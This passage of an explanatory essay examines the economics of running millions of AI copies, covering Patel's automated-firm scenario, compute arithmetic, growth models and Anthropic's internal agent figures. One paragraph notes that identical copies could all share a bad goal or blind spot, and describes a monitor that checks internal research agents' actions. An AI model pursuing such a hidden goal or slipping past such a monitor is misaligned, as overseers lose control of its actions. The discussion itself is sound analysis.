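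Management would change even more. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. Patel argues that this removes the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue goals other than the company's. A central model, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn through summaries, shared internal values or direct edits to its weights. Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running it, since one good decision could be worth billions.

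Patel then asks why successful companies don't clone themselves, a question he takes from the essayist Gwern Branwen. Branwen answers that companies are made up of people, who can't be copied. An automated firm could copy its staff, habits and knowledge into a new industry, and markets would select the versions that worked best. Such firms might also grow much larger than today's, because coordinating work inside them would take so little effort. But Patel doesn't think one firm must take over the economy. A company's internal plans still need profits and losses to correct them, and shareholders would know far less than the AI managers working for them.

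Some of this is already possible, and some assumes abilities that no experiment has shown:

| Step | What developers can do now | What Patel assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a skilled worker | Copy the weights, and one instance's cache and notes | A model that equals a leading engineer in all parts of the job |
| Fill management with copies | Run thousands of instances of one model | Copies that reliably pursue the company's goals |
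| Reabsorb what copies learn | Merge up to 16 specialists, distil about a dozen, or train on users' reactions | A way to keep rare discoveries from millions of copies |
| Communicate without misunderstanding | Fork a cache exactly | Faultless joining of caches with different histories |
| Copy a whole firm | Copy its models, software and files | Customers, factories and licences to go with them |

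The third step is the weakest. Patel writes that a firm would preserve every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies, but neither averaging nor distillation reliably keeps what only one copy has learned. In the management step, copies with the same weights may well share the same goals, but if training gives them a bad goal or a blind spot, all 30,000 managers have it. Anthropic uses a monitor rather than relying on its copies' good intentions. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the monitor checks every action of the company's internal research agents before they carry it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026.

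### Eight million instances

Patel doesn't estimate how many copies a company could run. As an illustration, suppose a developer has used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and can use the same amount of computing to run it for a year. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. With 100 billion active weights, and one multiplication and one addition per weight, a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. The computing would then pay for

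5 × 10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens

An instance that writes 10 tokens a second all year produces about 3.15 × 10⁸ tokens, so there is enough computing for

2.5 × 10¹⁵ / (3.15 × 10⁸) ≈ 8 million instances

This leaves out several costs:

- Instances also have to read, and an agent working on a large program may read far more tokens than it writes.
- Attention over a long context takes extra operations for every token.
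- Chips usually reach a smaller share of their maximum speed when they write text than when they train.
- The developer needs chips for customers, experiments and the next training run.
- Each instance needs memory for its KV cache.

Memory limits alone could cut the number of instances drastically. About 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, running all year at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, would supply the 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To run 8 million instances, each GPU would have to serve 200. If every instance had a context of 40,000 tokens and a cache like Qwen3 8B's, the 200 caches would need 1.2 terabytes of memory, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. Only about 13 caches would fit, even without leaving room for the weights, and the total would fall to about half a million instances. Newer models compress their caches, so the real number could be much higher. The number of instances also doesn't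 measure how much useful work they do.

### Train once, deploy many

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who helped Patel, also make an economic argument for the value of copying in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs but need only a few dozen to run one copy, which can serve many conversations at once. They can therefore spread the cost of training over any number of copies. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that doubling all the computing more than doubles the output.

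It rests on two assumptions. First, running twice as many copies produces twice as much. Second, a developer can get the same output with less computing for running the model by spending more on its training, or the other way round. For example, longer training can make a small model as good as a larger one that costs more to run. If T is the computing for training and I the computing for running the model (inference), these assumptions give

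output = constant × I × T^c

The exponent c is the exchange rate between the two kinds of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Their worked example uses c = 1:

| | Training (operations) | Running (operations) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Twice as many copies | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| More training | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 |
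| Both | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Doubling everything gives four times the output, and would give 2.8 times if c were 0.5. Human economies also have increasing returns, because more researchers discover better technology that everyone can use, but one person's training can't be copied to a thousand others. The trade-off works only over a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training no longer helps with a given task.

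The article then imagines an economy in which AI makes the chips that run AI. K is the number of chips, and a share q of them does training:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

With c = 1, q = ½ and both K and T starting at 1, the number of chips is 1.9 after one unit of time, 6.3 after two and about 400 after three, and it becomes infinite after 3.14. No real economy could do this, and Epoch AI calls many of the assumptions unrealistic, including that chips never wear out. But the example shows how strongly growth can accelerate when more chips mean both more copies and better ones.

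Twice as many copies plausibly do twice as much when each serves a different customer. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, gives figures from the company's IPO filing that are consistent with this. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, while its staff had grown a little more than fivefold. Better models and rising demand also contributed to the revenue growth. Research output is less likely to grow in proportion to the number of copies, because many of them may be looking for the same discovery.

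### The penalty for parallel research

Economists often describe research with a model by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = N^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to reach the same ability with half the training computing. N is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress becomes when more of them work at the same time, and β determines how much harder further progress gets as A grows. If λ is below 1, a hundred researchers achieve less than a hundred times as much as one:

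| Researchers | Rate of progress if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 million | 8 million | 2,800 | 53 |

These values of λ are only examples, and Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate λ separately. The ratio λ/β is much easier to estimate from past data, because when research effort grows steadily, its growth rate multiplied by this ratio gives the growth rate of efficiency. They estimate that research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1. But λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 fit this equally well. If a company suddenly increased its research effort a hundredfold, progress would at first be a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5.

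Fewer copies can do the same work if each one is more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one number. Older estimates imply that one extra ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, one copy of a model that scores 10 points higher would be worth between 4.5 and 20 copies of the old one. These estimates are very rough because they combine two studies with different tasks and generations of models.

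### Would pooled learning raise λ?

Hinton's argument suggests that copies might escape much of this penalty by sharing what they learn, but whether they can depends on what causes it. One cause is duplicated work. If 100 researchers each choose at random from 100 equally promising projects, without telling the others, they will start about 63 different projects. Copies of one model may tend to choose the same project, as they did with river metaphors for time. If each has an 80% chance of choosing that one, they will start only about 19. A shared list of who is doing what would raise the number to 100 in either case.

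Larger teams duplicate more work if the number of good projects stays the same, so preventing duplication could raise λ. Other benefits of sharing would leave it unchanged. For example, if better notes double every researcher's productivity whatever the team's size, progress doubles too, but a hundredfold increase in staff still multiplies progress by the same factor as before.

Sharing also requires more reading as the team grows. If 30,000 agents each wrote 1,000 tokens of notes a day, a reader would need to process 30 million tokens a day to keep up. Summarising the notes or training on them would reduce the reading but lose details.

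Pooling what copies learn can't help when the next step depends on a result that nobody has yet, but it would probably raise λ compared with the same copies working in isolation. It is much less clear whether pooling would raise λ above that of a well-organised group of human specialists, since the specialists start with more varied knowledge and ideas.

### Experiments take time

Even perfectly coordinated copies would have to wait for experiments. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for thinking and programming and four for test runs on GPUs. Unlimited copies working infinitely fast would still need four weeks for the test runs, so the project could go at most 2.5 times as fast. The copies also compete with the experiments for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training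 runs.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research group Forethought accepts that limited computing for experiments and the months it takes to train each new generation of AI would slow progress. But it estimates that AI software is improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. In its model, AI that took over this research could therefore keep accelerating progress, even on a fixed number of chips. The estimate comes from a period when computing for experiments was also growing quickly, so it may overstate what extra researchers could do without more chips.

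A broader reply is that automation in one field can relieve shortages in another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors, where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to other tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet, because somebody still has to build the chips, power stations and laboratories.

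The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth can become infinite only if generation time, the time each generation of AI takes to build the next, better one, rapidly approaches zero. If every generation took six months, growth could be faster than exponential as long as each jump were larger than the last, but it couldn't become infinite by any fixed date. If each generation took half as long as the one before, the times would be 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. These add up to 12 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into a year. The chip economy above meets Ord's condition by construction, because new chips and extra training take effect immediately.

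Anthropic has made a forecast similar to Patel's. In one of the futures described in its *When AI builds itself*, companies with 100 people could do the work of organisations with 100,000. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that the company also names things intelligence can't speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use. Even a million copies that planned the drug trial very well would still have to wait decades for the results.

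### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If one simply counts agents, the first part quickly came true at Anthropic. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. By the company's own rating, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

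The pace of research has risen much less than the amount of AI work:

| At Anthropic | Change |
|---|---|
| Internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, January to September 2026 | More than 250 times |
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | More than 45 times |
| Pace at which its models improve, October 2026 compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |

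The first two figures come from the filing that Rai describes. The third is METR's estimate, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unpublished results. It put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

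If the 250-fold increase in use had caused the whole doubling, the exponent would be only about 0.13, since 250^0.13 is about 2. This isn't an estimate of λ, because much of the use was outside research, better models may take months to appear, and the number of people and chips didn't grow nearly as fast. But it is a reason not to treat the number of agents as a measure of progress.

People have become a bottleneck for AI agents. In a study of its own workforce that Anthropic published in October, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Setting up, directing and supervising AI took 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. A Russian news report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds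 that reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take some teams more than half the working week. It also notes that agents' working hours don't measure useful output.

METR's estimate is considerably higher than Anthropic's earlier statements suggested. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one the company had observed. The essay's own guess is that a fivefold increase in the speed of researchers' work would be enough. The newer figure fits that guess better, although the productivity gains are mostly self-reported. In informal polls in October, some employees put theirs as high as 12 times.

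The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version. METR's index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimated speedup also varies widely with the choice of starting date. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses ECI trends that Anthropic published in April. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends heavily on one model released two months later.

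### Does the acceleration feed itself?

A company can double its pace without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more people, chips or other outside inputs. They estimated in September 2026 how close AI research was to that point. By their figures, a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1%, and multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 ECI points. If one extra ECI point raises research effort by a fraction e, the loop sustains itself when

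1 × e × 6.5 > 1

so e must be above about 0.15, or 15%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain with a model from this period, which comes to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.56 of another, which leads to 0.32 of another, and so on. The additions come to about 1.3 points in total and then die out. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold.

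Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. Research also needs chips, so speeding up people's work raises total research effort by a smaller factor. But they expect the gain per point to be increasing. It was surely larger between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-1 and GPT-2. The 12-fold gains that some Anthropic employees reported in October don't show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because they were the highest answers in informal polls and concerned a newer model.

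Two of the economists, in a note published by METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want AI companies to release more data. Estimating how much an additional copy contributes requires knowing the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for this at any company.
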